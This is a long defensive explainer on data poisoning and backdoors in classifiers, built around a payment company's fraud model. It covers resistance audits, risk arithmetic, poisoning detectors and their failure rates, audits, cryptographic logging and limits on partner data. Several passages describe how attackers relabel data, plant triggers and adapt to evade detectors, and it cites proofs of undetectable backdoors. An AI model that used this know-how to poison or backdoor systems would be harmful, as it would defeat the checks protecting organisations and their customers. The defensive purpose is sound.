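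The Mithridates audit trains 27 models on data in which 0.001% to 1% of the records are poisoned. The "resistance point" is roughly the share of poisoned records at which the backdoor's success rate is halfway between its minimum and maximum. Mithridates then searches for training settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the amount of random noise added to labels, that resist the backdoor without losing much accuracy. During this search, it poisons records at twice the original resistance point. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 99 models per dataset to find ordinary settings and 360 to find resistant ones.

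The last column below converts their percentages into approximate numbers of records.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy | Resistance point | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 |
| CelebA: whether a celebrity is smiling | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 |
| CIFAR-10: small photographs | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 |
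| ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 |
| RTE: whether one text implies another | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 |

The new settings raised resistance by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. They also increased the amount of poisoned data needed for four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Larger gains in resistance reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 74.5% when resistance rose about ninefold, and to 46.9% when it rose about a hundredfold.

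The resistant settings might harm a fraud classifier more than these averages indicate, because settings that stop a model from learning a rare trigger can also stop it from learning a rare class. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. Fraud is the payment company's rare class, so the search should select settings that preserve the share of thefts caught rather than overall accuracy.

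The method may also work poorly on tabular data. In a transaction with 20 fields, one field is 5% of the input, and an attacker could practically use an exact payment amount as a trigger of that size. The planted backdoor would no longer be easier to learn than every realistic one, so the company couldn't treat the resistance point as a minimum. Mithridates also doesn't measure the effect of relabelling thefts, so the company would need to test that separately.

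### Attacks that the tests don't simulate

A test is evidence only about the alterations that the tester tried. If relabelling 100 thefts did no damage in any of the 20 merchant categories, it might still do damage in a group defined by country and hour together. Testing every possible alteration is infeasible. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied how well a training set withstands label changes meant to alter the prediction for one chosen input. They proved that measuring this exactly is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which means that no known method is fast on every large dataset. They instead calculate lower and upper bounds on the number of label changes needed. A valid lower bound is stronger evidence than a failed attack, because it covers every set of label changes smaller than the bound.

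A measured minimum for backdoors isn't a guarantee either, so a company that measured a resistance point of 20 records shouldn't conclude that 19 are harmless. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned record can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network. The attacker needs to know only general facts, such as the size of the training set and the range of its values. The proof shows that such attacks are mathematically possible, but it doesn't show that they would work on a bank's database.

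The copied data may also already contain poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between their planted backdoor and others in the same data. A relabelling test is more vulnerable to existing poison. If somebody relabelled 60 thefts last year, the supposedly clean models already miss some fraud, and the test will underestimate the damage.

### Expected loss for the fraud classifier

Suppose the company loses $80,000 a month and takes six months to find and repair the fault. The missed fraud comes to $480,000, and cleaning the data and retraining the model cost another $120,000, so the impact is $600,000. With the 1.5% yearly likelihood estimated earlier, the expected loss is

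> 0.015 × $600,000 = $9,000 a year.

If the company ended the attack after one month, the impact would be $200,000 and the expected loss $3,000. If ending it took a year, the impact would be $1.08 million and the expected loss $16,200. The likelihood is even less certain. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 14%, which gives an expected loss between $1,200 and $84,000.

The calculation also assumes that every attack path has the same impact. If an attack by fraudsters cost $200,000, while attacks by insiders or a partner bank's staff still cost $600,000, the expected loss would be about $5,000. The company should multiply likelihood by impact for each path and add the results.

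The expected loss of $9,000 a year is an average. Most years will cost nothing, and about one in 67 will cost $600,000. A large bank can treat the average as a running expense, but a company with $400,000 in reserve could go bankrupt after a $600,000 loss. A 30% chance of losing $30,000 in a year has the same expected loss and would be much easier to survive.

### Injury, death and the likelihood–impact matrix

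Expected loss is a reasonable measure of financial harm because a company can offset bad years with good ones and compensate its customers. It is a poor measure when people could be injured or killed. For example, a hospital might use a classifier to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. A 1.5% annual chance that poisoning leads to two deaths gives an expected 0.03 deaths a year. A 0.0015% annual chance of 2,000 deaths gives the same figure, though few people would regard the two risks as equal.

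To express the risk in dollars, the hospital would have to put a price on a life, and the result would depend heavily on that price. It would also depend on a small probability that nobody can estimate well; the payment company's highest plausible estimate is 70 times its lowest. If the hospital leaves out a control, it saves money while its patients bear the risk of death. The hospital can still use expected deaths to compare two safeguards, but that figure shouldn't alone determine whether it accepts the risk.

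A likelihood–impact matrix, the heat map mentioned earlier, avoids the multiplication. The assessor chooses a row for the likelihood and a column for the impact, and the cell gives the response. If the matrix treats the two scales alike, however, a rare fatal accident can get the same rating as a frequent nuisance. An organisation whose systems could hurt people can prevent this by giving injury and death a column with stricter responses, as in this invented example:

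| Likelihood in a year | Loss up to $100,000 | Loss above $100,000 | Injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Reduce | Reduce | Stop using the model |
| 1% to 10% | Accept | Reduce | Stop using the model |
| 0.1% to 1% | Accept | Accept | Reduce |
| Below 0.1% | Accept | Accept | Reduce, or get a director's approval |

With a likelihood of 1.5% a year and an impact of $600,000, the payment company should reduce its risk. At 0.2%, the low end of its likelihood range, it could accept the risk, so the matrix doesn't remove the uncertainty about likelihood. If a model with the same 1.5% likelihood controlled a ship's watertight doors, the operator would have to stop using it. No likelihood in the matrix's last column is low enough for automatic acceptance.

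The matrix is crude, since one death and a hundred fall in the same column. The row should reflect the combined likelihood of all paths, which separate ratings can hide. The organisation may be able to move the risk to a different column by changing what the model's output triggers. For example, the ship's operator could require a crew member to confirm that the doorway is clear before the door closes.

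## Detecting poisoned records and poisoned models

A company can look for poisoning by checking the records and labels, by training a model on them and studying its behavior on each record, or by testing the finished model. Two rates describe how well a check on records works. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned records it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean records it flags. When very little of the data is poisoned, the false-positive rate matters more, though papers tend to stress detection.

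### Checks on records and labels

These checks don't need a trained model, so the company can run them before training, whatever type of classifier it uses.

| Check | Input | Computation | Output | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison between sources or over time | Counts by label, category, analyst and partner | Differences from other sources or earlier periods | Groups that changed more than chance would explain | The baseline is poisoned too, or honest behaviour changed |
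| Duplicate search | The features of every record | Exact and near matches | Matching records, especially with conflicting labels | The attacker alters existing records or varies the copies |
| Outlier search | The features of records with the same label | Distance from typical records | A ranking of the strangest records | Poisoned records look ordinary |
| Second labelling | A record and the evidence behind its label | A new verdict from somebody who hasn't seen the old one | Disagreements | The evidence misleads both people |

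Comparisons work best on small groups. If thefts occur independently and at a steady rate, a merchant category that averages 150 a year will usually stay within about 25 of that average, so a fall to 50 would be obvious. The total for the whole dataset would fall only from 2,000 to 1,900, which the company might attribute to a good year. An attacker could avoid detection by relabelling ten thefts in each of ten such categories, but the score in each would then fall only from 75% to 70%, and the company would still block the payments.

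The company can also compare how many complaints each analyst rejects. Suppose cardholders make 4,000 complaints a year about the company's own transactions, 1,600 of them about real thefts, and a script divides them at random among five analysts. An honest analyst would reject about 480 of 800 complaints, give or take 30. One who also rejected 100 genuine complaints would reject about 580. This comparison fails if analysts choose their own cases, because their rejection rates then differ for innocent reasons.

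An attacker can leave simple totals unchanged by relabelling 100 thefts in one category as legitimate and 100 legitimate payments in another as fraud. The fraud share stays at 1%, and every category has as many payments as before. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) prove in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* that poisoning can change the relationship between two fields without changing the distribution of either. They studied models that generate images, but the arithmetic also applies to a table of payments. To detect such a change, the company has to compare pairs of fields. With 20 fields there are 190 pairs, so if it investigates every pair whose change had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance, it should expect about two false alarms each time it runs the check.

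A duplicate search would expose the basic attack of Jagielski and colleagues, which adds copies of real records with the wrong label. It would also find legitimate duplicates, such as monthly subscriptions. It can't find existing records that were relabelled, because relabelling creates no new records.

Outlier searches have a similar weakness. The relabelled thefts in the merchant category look like 50 honest payments, so a search based on features will flag all 150 or none. Removing outliers automatically is also risky in fraud detection, because rare payments are often the ones the model most needs to learn from. OWASP suggests filtering out records above one threshold and investigating those that exceed only a lower one.

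Second labelling is slow, but it can catch relabelling that leaves no statistical trace. The second person needs the case file or a call to the cardholder as well as the transaction. Human review is less useful against hidden triggers. Cinà and colleagues describe image backdoors in which each poisoned image has a different trigger that even an excellent observer would struggle to see.

### Checks that use a trained model

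#### Measuring the effect of a record

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a defence developed for spam filters, tests whether a record makes the model worse. The defender trains one model on some training data and another on the same data plus the record, compares their performance on a validation set with reliable labels, and rejects the record if it lowers performance too much.

This works poorly when each record does little harm alone. Relabelling one of the 150 thefts lowers the category's score from 75% to 74.5%, which doesn't change any decisions. The company could instead test records in batches, such as all the labels from one analyst. It should measure changes in the score or the loss as well as accuracy, because leaving out all 100 relabelled thefts would only raise the score from 25% to 50%, which is still too low to block the payments.

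RONI also fails against backdoors. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the defender's validation data don't contain the trigger, so validation doesn't reveal the harm. They add that repeated retraining makes such methods infeasible for deep networks.

Influence estimates avoid most of the retraining. They start from a finished model, its training records and a prediction of interest, and approximate how the loss on that prediction would change if training had left out a given record:

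> change in loss at x when training omits z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training records, ∇L(x) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on the two records, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means the model would handle x better without z. If a cardholder reports a theft that the classifier missed, the company can rank its training records by this value and review the labels of the most harmful ones.

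Finding poisoned records with influence functions requires a known mistake to start from. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because backdoors cause no errors on typical test inputs. The influence approximation is also less reliable for large neural networks and doesn't work for random forests.

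#### Spectral signatures

A neural network turns each input into a series of internal representations, which are lists of numbers, before it makes a prediction. A backdoor trigger is such a good predictor of the label that training amplifies it, so poisoned records end up with different representations from clean records that have the same label. Spectral signatures measure this difference in five steps:

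1. Train a network on the suspect data, and take the representation R(x) of every record from one of the last layers.
2. For each label, calculate the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each record's representation.
3. Put the centred representations into a matrix, one per row, and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which records with that label vary most.
4. Give each record the score

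> s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

5. Remove the records with the highest scores under each label and retrain. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number that the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if the squared distance between their average representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on the variance within each group. The groups must therefore be further apart when there is less poison. The required distance is about 11σ at ε = 5%, but about 109σ if 100 relabelled thefts are hidden among 198,000 legitimate payments. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work at smaller distances.

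Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 attacks in their main results, one round of removal eliminated every poisoned image. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2%. The network had also learned this backdoor least well, which fits the explanation that the signal comes from learning the backdoor.

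With 250 poisoned images in the dataset, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even if it catches every poisoned image, it also discards 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset.

#### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also looks for two groups of records under one label. Chen and colleagues record the activations (the numbers a network computes) in the last hidden layer and compress them to ten dimensions. They then divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each record to the nearer of two centres. The method flags a whole cluster as suspicious rather than scoring each record.

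Since k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, the defender must decide whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- Train a new model without the cluster, then use it to classify the cluster's records. If it mostly assigns them to some other class, they are probably mislabelled.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, whereas poisoned records formed a cluster about as large as their share of the class.
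- Calculate a silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A high score suggests poison.

They found the retraining test the most reliable. In the original experiments, with 10% to 33% of a class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean records almost perfectly for handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images instead was only 58.6% accurate when 10% of the data was poisoned.

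The payment company's case is much harder. The 100 relabelled thefts would make up 0.05% of the "legitimate" class, and k-means would probably split that class by a much larger natural difference, such as the one between online and in-shop payments. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that poisoned and clean records don't separate well when the trigger is subtle.

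#### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Deep k-NN, a simpler check, compares each record with the records whose representations are most similar and flags it if its label differs from most of theirs. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) tested this and another method, HOLMES, on image sets in which 5% to 15% of the images were poisoned. Nearly all the images the two methods flagged were poisoned, but they typically found only 75–80% of the poisoned ones.

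A majority vote can do harm once the attacker controls the majority. After the attack on the merchant category, 150 of the 200 similar payments are labelled "legitimate". The check therefore misses the relabelled thefts, which agree with most of their neighbours, and flags the 50 thefts that are still labelled correctly. If the company deleted the flagged records, it would remove the last evidence of fraud in that category.

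### How the detectors perform in recent tests

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared their detector with eight others on twelve backdoor attacks. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with 1% to 5% of the images poisoned.

| Detector | What it looks for | Average detection | Average false positives | Detection in its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Predictions that shift when parts of the network are switched off at random | 74.1% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
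| SCAn | Two populations within one class | 40.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | 81.2% | 3.9% | 40.8% |
| FLARE | Anomalies across several layers | 41.3% | 10.3% | 0% |
| AGPD | Unusual activation gradients | 71.2% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Confusion Training | Records that the model still fits when training adds deliberate errors | 80.3% | 2.8% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | A more robust form of spectral signature | 86.0% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
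| SAM-Beatrix | Beatrix, after training that amplifies backdoors | 83.2% | 5.0% | 63.7% |
| SCR | Shared features that trusted images can't explain | 99.7% | 2.0% | 98.2% |

Each of the eight older detectors missed more than a third of the poison in at least one attack. SPECTRE did so even though Yang and colleagues took the unusual step of specifying which class was poisoned and how many poisoned images to look for. SCAn's detection rate counts as 0% in the seven of the twelve attacks where it failed to identify the poisoned class.

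SCR's lead warrants some caution because its inventors ran the comparison and included only backdoors that worked more than 80% of the time. The method uses 30 trusted images per class. It represents each suspect image as a weighted average of trusted images with the same label, subtracts that average, and looks for a pattern shared across the remainders. In retraining tests, removing the flagged images reduced the average attack success rate to below 1%, while removing the same number of images at random left it at about 60% or more.

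The payment company couldn't use SCR as published. Before flagging individual records, SCR picks out suspicious classes by dividing each class's distance from the median of all classes by the median distance. With only two classes, both are equally far from the median, so neither can score above 1. The default threshold is 10, so SCR would never flag anything. When Yang and colleagues switched this screening off, the average false-positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

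Detectors can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) retested both 2018 methods with a small network, running each setting five times. Activation clustering found 91.6% of the poisoned images when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set was poisoned, and 96% when 5% was. At 10%, it found none, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

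The likely reason is that the poisoned images then made up half of their class, while the detector flagged a cluster only if it contained at most 35% of the class. Spectral signatures did little better than chance at that rate, which is expected because two groups of equal size lie equally far from their common average and get similar scores. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, but the failures follow from how the methods work.

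Detection methods also raise false alarms on clean data. Tamang found that activation clustering flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of clean CIFAR-10 images in two of five runs and none in the other three. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that the selection rules of its filter for paired images and text may remove examples even when the data contain no poison. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), a program that scans code for known faults flagged 91 of 1,200 clean samples, or 7.6%. It also missed many poisoned samples, but was the best of the methods tested. Even a large number of flags therefore doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the data.

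Most of this evidence comes from tests on images. *CatBack* (2025), which introduces an attack on tabular data, reports that spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of cases. None of these tests used a poisoning rate as low as the payment company's 0.05% or measured how well a detector finds thefts that an insider has relabelled.

### Checks on the finished model

#### A trusted set and subgroup tests

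Testing a finished model requires a trusted set of records with reliable labels. The payment company could build one by phoning the cardholders behind a selection of payments and storing the results where its analysts, administrators and data engineers can't change them. Relying on the labels already in the database isn't enough, because they may be false.

The company then runs the model on the trusted set and calculates the share of thefts caught in each category. Suppose a sound model catches 90% of thefts in every category, and the company has 20 trusted thefts from each of 20 categories. If it investigates any category in which the model catches 13 or fewer, it has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across the 20 categories. A poisoned model that catches only 30% of thefts in its target category will almost certainly trigger an investigation. If the model still catches 60%,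 the chance of an investigation is about 75%.

This test needs 400 confirmed thefts, a fifth as many as in the company's whole training set. It also fails if the attack targets a group that the company didn't define. Dividing each category by hour of the day would create 480 groups. At the same 20 thefts per group, the test would then need 9,600 confirmed thefts, more than the company has ever recorded. The company should therefore start with the groups in which missed fraud would cost the most.

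#### Searches for triggers

A trigger search looks for a small change to clean inputs that makes the finished model give the same answer for nearly all of them. With images, a common approach is to calculate the smallest such change for each possible answer and investigate any answer that needs an unusually small one.

The payment company can search more directly. It takes 200 trusted records of thefts that the classifier blocks, replaces the amount in each with every value from $0.01 to $2,000, and looks for amounts at which most of the thefts suddenly pass. This takes 40 million predictions, which an ordinary computer can make. Searching for a trigger that combines an amount with one of 500 merchant codes would take 20 billion, and more complicated triggers soon make a full search impractical. Some of the amounts found will not be signs of poisoning, since very small payments may really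 be safe.

Searches also become less reliable when the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes the low detection rates in its main tests to low poisoning rates, and notes that the original papers on the older detectors used much higher ones. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MMBD, which examines trained models, detected 66% to 98% of the backdoored ones, depending on the attack.

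STRIP, another technique that OWASP lists, tests inputs while the model is in use. It keeps part of an input fixed, changes the rest at random, and checks whether the prediction changes. If the model still classifies a payment as legitimate however the other fields change, the fixed field may be a trigger. Honest payments can produce the same result if one field, such as a tiny amount, is enough to determine the prediction.

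#### Comparing several models

OWASP also suggests dividing the training data at random, training a model on each part, and treating disagreement between the models as a sign of poisoning. It warns that this works less well as the amount of poison grows. In the payment company's case, the method would fail even with 100 poisoned records. If the company trained ten models, each would get about 15 of the 150 thefts in the category, ten of them relabelled, along with five legitimate lookalikes. All ten models would agree, giving these payments a score of about 25%.

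Dividing the data by source would reveal more. If one analyst handled all the relabelled cases, a model trained without that analyst's cases would treat the category differently from one trained with them. The company could also leave out each partner bank's data in turn, as long as the remaining sources contain enough thefts of the relevant kind.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, a lower false-positive rate than any detector in the CIFAR-10 comparison achieved except SCAn. In the payment company's 200,000 records, 100 of them poisoned, it would find 90 of the 100. It would also flag 1% of the 199,900 clean records, or 1,999. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

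> 90 / (90 + 1,999) ≈ 4.3%.

More generally, if r is the poisoning rate, the precision is

> (detection rate × r) / (detection rate × r + false-positive rate × (1 − r)).

Catching all 100 poisoned records would raise the detector's precision only to 4.8%. For half of the flags to be correct at a 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%. SCR's lowest average false-positive rate, 0.23% on the Tiny ImageNet photographs, would produce about 460 false alarms among the payment company's records, and about 18% of the flags would be correct.

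Requiring two detectors to agree removes fewer false positives when both make the same mistakes, as they often do, because an unusual customer looks unusual to both. If their mistakes were independent, two detectors of this quality would jointly flag 81 poisoned records and only 20 clean ones, so 80% of the flags would be right. *TraceGuard* found that agreement among several features did not eliminate false positives. Requiring agreement can also miss poison that one detector would catch. In one of Tamang's runs on chest X-rays, activation clustering alone found all the poison with no false positives, but requiring spectral signatures to agree cut detection to 61.7%.

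A precision of 4.3% is much too low to justify deleting records automatically or accusing an analyst, but it is still useful for choosing which records to review. The 2,089 flagged records would contain 90 poisoned ones, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. This assumes that the detector performs as well on the company's payments as it did in the laboratory, which the company can test by running it on the altered copies from its retraining experiment.

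### What an audit can show

In a random audit, somebody draws a sample of the records and checks each one. A sample of 2,000 is 1% of the company's dataset, so each poisoned record has a 99% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 100 is

> 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This helps only if the reviewer recognises a poisoned record. If reviewers notice half of the false labels they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 39%. The company can estimate what share they notice by planting false labels, as in the earlier test of its reviewers.

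If perfect reviewers check 2,000 records and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the poisoned share of the dataset is about 0.15%, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. That bound is 300 records, three times as many as the attacker needs. If the reviewers notice only half of the false labels, it doubles to 600. Perfect reviewers would have to check about 5,900 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 poisoned records.

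#### Sampling where false labels matter

The company can do better by sampling from the records an attacker would have reason to mislabel. If an analyst in the earlier example rejected 100 genuine complaints, the 2,500 rejected complaints include those 100 and 2,400 that deserved rejection. A random sample of 250 rejected complaints would contain about ten false labels, and would miss all 100 less than once in 10,000 audits. It requires reviewing an eighth as many complaints as the sample of 2,000.

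The company can also review more payments in categories with large losses, which gives it a better chance of finding the attacks that would hurt it most. However, it learns little about the records it doesn't sample. An audit of rejected complaints, for example, would miss an administrator who relabelled thefts without touching the complaints. An employee who learns the sampling rule in advance can also avoid the groups it favours. The company should therefore also draw a small sample from the whole dataset.

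#### Comparing labels with an independent source

Reviewers can check every record against an independent source. Suppose the finance department keeps its own ledger of refunds for stolen payments. A script can compare all 200,000 labels with the ledger in seconds and list the payments that the company refunded as thefts but labelled "legitimate". If the ledger shows a refund for 90% of thefts and 0.1% of legitimate payments, the list will contain about 90 relabelled thefts and 198 innocent mismatches. Reviewers will then have only 288 cases to examine, almost a third of them poisoned.

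The source must be independent of the change the company is looking for. If an administrator relabels a theft months after the refund, the ledger will contradict the new label. But if finance pays refunds only after an analyst confirms the theft, an analyst who rejects a genuine complaint will also prevent the refund, so the ledger will match the false label. In that case, a report from the cardholder's bank would be better evidence. For partner data, the company could ask to see the banks' refund records, if the agreements allow it.

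### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which detector the company uses can often make it less effective by making poisoned records look more like clean ones. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering, though they said the question needed more work. Researchers have since designed attacks that reduce the separation between clean and poisoned activations, which the method relies on. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests of one such attack, Adap-Blend, five of the eight older detectors caught less than 20% of the poisoned records or couldn't identify the poisoned class.

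A published detection rate is therefore an estimate of how often a method catches attackers who don't adapt to it. The company can make adapting harder by hiding its thresholds and sampling rules from people who can change the data. OWASP also recommends protecting the detection tools themselves, because an intruder who can edit them doesn't need to disguise the poisoning.

There are also mathematical limits on what a search of the finished model can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their results rest on several assumptions:

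- The attacker carries out the training, or at least controls its random choices. Changing some of the training data isn't enough.
- The defender has limited computing power. In the theory, this means that the defender's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier, and a defender who can only submit inputs and read the outputs will not find an input that reveals it.
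- For a defender who can inspect every parameter, the proofs cover only particular kinds of model, such as one that learns from randomly generated features. They also need stronger assumptions about which problems are hard.

An analyst who relabels thefts doesn't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't show that such an attack is undetectable. The theorem matters more if the payment company hires an outside firm to train the classifier, or if an engineer can secretly change the training program. In those cases, a trigger search that finds nothing can't rule out a backdoor, however good the search is. To rule one out, the company would have to control training or retrain the model itself.

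## Preventing tampering and limiting its effect

### Write access and approval

The cheapest defence against relabelling is to let fewer people change labels. OWASP recommends access control on the principle of least privilege, giving each person only the rights their work requires. In the earlier example, 60 accounts could change a label, but only 20 had done so in three months. If each account holder has a 0.05% chance of trying to poison the data in a given year, withdrawing the right from the other 40 lowers the chance of at least one attempt from about 3% to 1%. OWASP also lists staff screening and encryption of stored data. Encryption hinders somebody who steals a disk, but not an analyst whose software decrypts the records for their work.

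The 20 people who need access remain a risk. The company can limit it by separating collection, labelling and approval, so that no one person can add a false label to the training set. The payment software records the transaction, an analyst decides on the label, and a different person approves it. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the configuration of AI agents, and the same division suits labels. Approval matters most when an analyst rejects a complaint or reverses a verdict, because a theft could then be labelled "legitimate". The company's analysts rightly reject about 2,400 complaints a year, so checking those rejections would take 200 hours a year at five minutes each.

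Approval can work even if the approver misses most false verdicts. In the merchant category from the earlier calculation, the attacker has to relabel at least 50 of the 150 thefts before such payments get through. An approver who recognises only one false verdict in ten would object to five of those 50 on average, and has a 99.5% chance of objecting at least once. One objection looks like an honest mistake, but five objections to the same analyst's verdicts on the same kind of merchant should start an investigation. Approval fails if the approver approves verdicts without opening the case files, or is working with the attacker. It also fails if an administrator can edit the database directly, so the training program should reject any label that lacks a valid approval.

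### Change logs, hashes and signatures

An administrator who can change a label can often change the log as well. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends recording changes in a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger. People can add entries to the ledger but can't edit or delete old ones. If someone relabels a theft, the old label stays on record beside the new one.

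Much of this protection relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash. If one label among 200,000 changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The company can compute the hash when it approves a training set and again just before training, then compare the two.

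A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not where. OWASP suggests storing hashes of individual data elements. One SHA-256 hash for each of the company's 200,000 records would take up only 6.4 megabytes and show which records had changed. Hashes can also protect the ledger. If every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an administrator who edits an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. The company would notice this if it sent the latest hash each day to someone the administrator can't influence, such as its auditor.

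Anyone who can replace both a file and its stored hash can still hide a change. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer processes the hash with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check the result but can't produce a new signature. The NSA advises organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who later revises it sign the revision. An intruder would then need an analyst's key as well as the analyst's password.

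Hashes and signatures reveal only changes made after they were computed. Suppose an analyst rejects a genuine complaint in March and the company hashes its dataset in April. The false label is part of the hashed file, so every later check will succeed. The analyst's signature will be valid too, although it may help to prove who was responsible. The company should therefore sign each payment as soon as the software records it, and each label as soon as the analyst decides on it. The merging scripts legitimately change the file after that, so the company also has to rerun them on the signed inputs from time to time and check that the output has the same hash as the dataset in use.

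The NSA advises checking the database's certificate whenever a training run reads from the database. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the database for changes. It should decide beforehand who may override a failed check, because there will be pressure to deliver the new model on time.

A hash can show that a label changed but can't recover the old one. The company needs snapshots for that, meaning complete copies of the training set at particular moments. OWASP recommends versioning and rollback to pinpoint when a problem began and to restore the data. The company should keep its snapshots for longer than it thinks an attacker might wait before using a backdoor. Keeping them that long may conflict with rules on deleting customers' data, and the NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete old material even from an append-only database.

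### A separate training environment

OWASP recommends dividing training data storage into areas with separate access rights, such as data engineering, training and live operation. The payment company could run its training program on machines that analysts, administrators and application engineers can't log in to. A one-way job would deliver the data, check the signatures and run the company's poisoning checks. An attacker who controls an earlier step could still send in false records, but couldn't switch off the checks or alter the data afterwards.

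This order matters for defences that change the data. OWASP describes distorting untrusted data, for example by adding noise or removing fields, so that the model can't learn a trigger. The company could round every amount to the nearest $10 in training and in live use, so that a trigger of exactly $1,317.42 would look the same as every honest payment between $1,315 and $1,325. OWASP warns that distortion has no effect on attackers who can reach the data afterwards, so the company should do the rounding inside the training environment. Rounding wouldn't help against relabelled thefts, because their amounts are genuine.

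### Controls on partner data

The payment company can't withdraw a bank employee's access or put an approver in the bank's fraud department, so it has to get comparable protection through its agreements and how it handles the files.

Provenance records are a reasonable start. According to OWASP, they can include a dataset's origin, version and hash, the processing steps, and the people or groups who had access. For the two banks, the most useful entries would be the rule for labelling a payment "fraud" and the name of any outside firm that reviewed disputes. If the share of payments a bank labelled as fraud fell by half, the company could immediately check whether the rule or the reviewer had changed. A bank could also have its analysts sign each verdict, which would start the protection earlier than signing the finished file.

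The NSA says that users of outside data should strongly consider requiring a formal certification that the data is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this a good deal, because a bank that supplies data without ever checking for false labels could sign truthfully. A better certificate would state what the bank checked, for example that it compared a random sample of 500 labels with its refund records and found two errors.

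OWASP lists incident notification and cooperation with audits among the things to review in a supplier. The payment company's agreements should define an incident broadly enough to include a stolen account that could write labels, an employee dismissed for falsifying cases, and a breach at a subcontractor. They should also set a reporting deadline in days. At the earlier estimate of $80,000 in losses a month, a bank that waits three months to report a corrupt employee could cost the company $240,000.

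New files should stay in a holding area until the company has inspected them. The NSA advises against storing suspicious data. The comparisons and duplicate searches described earlier can run at this stage, when rejecting a delivery is still easy.

#### Capping a source's share

The company can also limit how much of any group of similar payments comes from one source. Suppose the honest records in a group would give it a score of p, and one source supplies a share s of the group's records. If that source labels everything it supplies as "legitimate", the score falls to (1 − s)p. To keep the score above the blocking threshold t, the company needs

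> s < 1 − t/p.

With p = 75% and t = 50%, the source must supply less than a third of the group. This matches the earlier example, in which 100 invented payments made up a third of the enlarged category and lowered its score to exactly 50%. With a cap of 25%, the score would fall to about 56% at worst.

The formula applies only when one source is dishonest. If the two banks each supplied a quarter of the category and both were compromised, the score could fall to 37.5%. The cap also gives little protection to groups on which the classifier already performs poorly. If the honest score is 55%, a dishonest source could lower it to 50% by supplying only 9% of the records.

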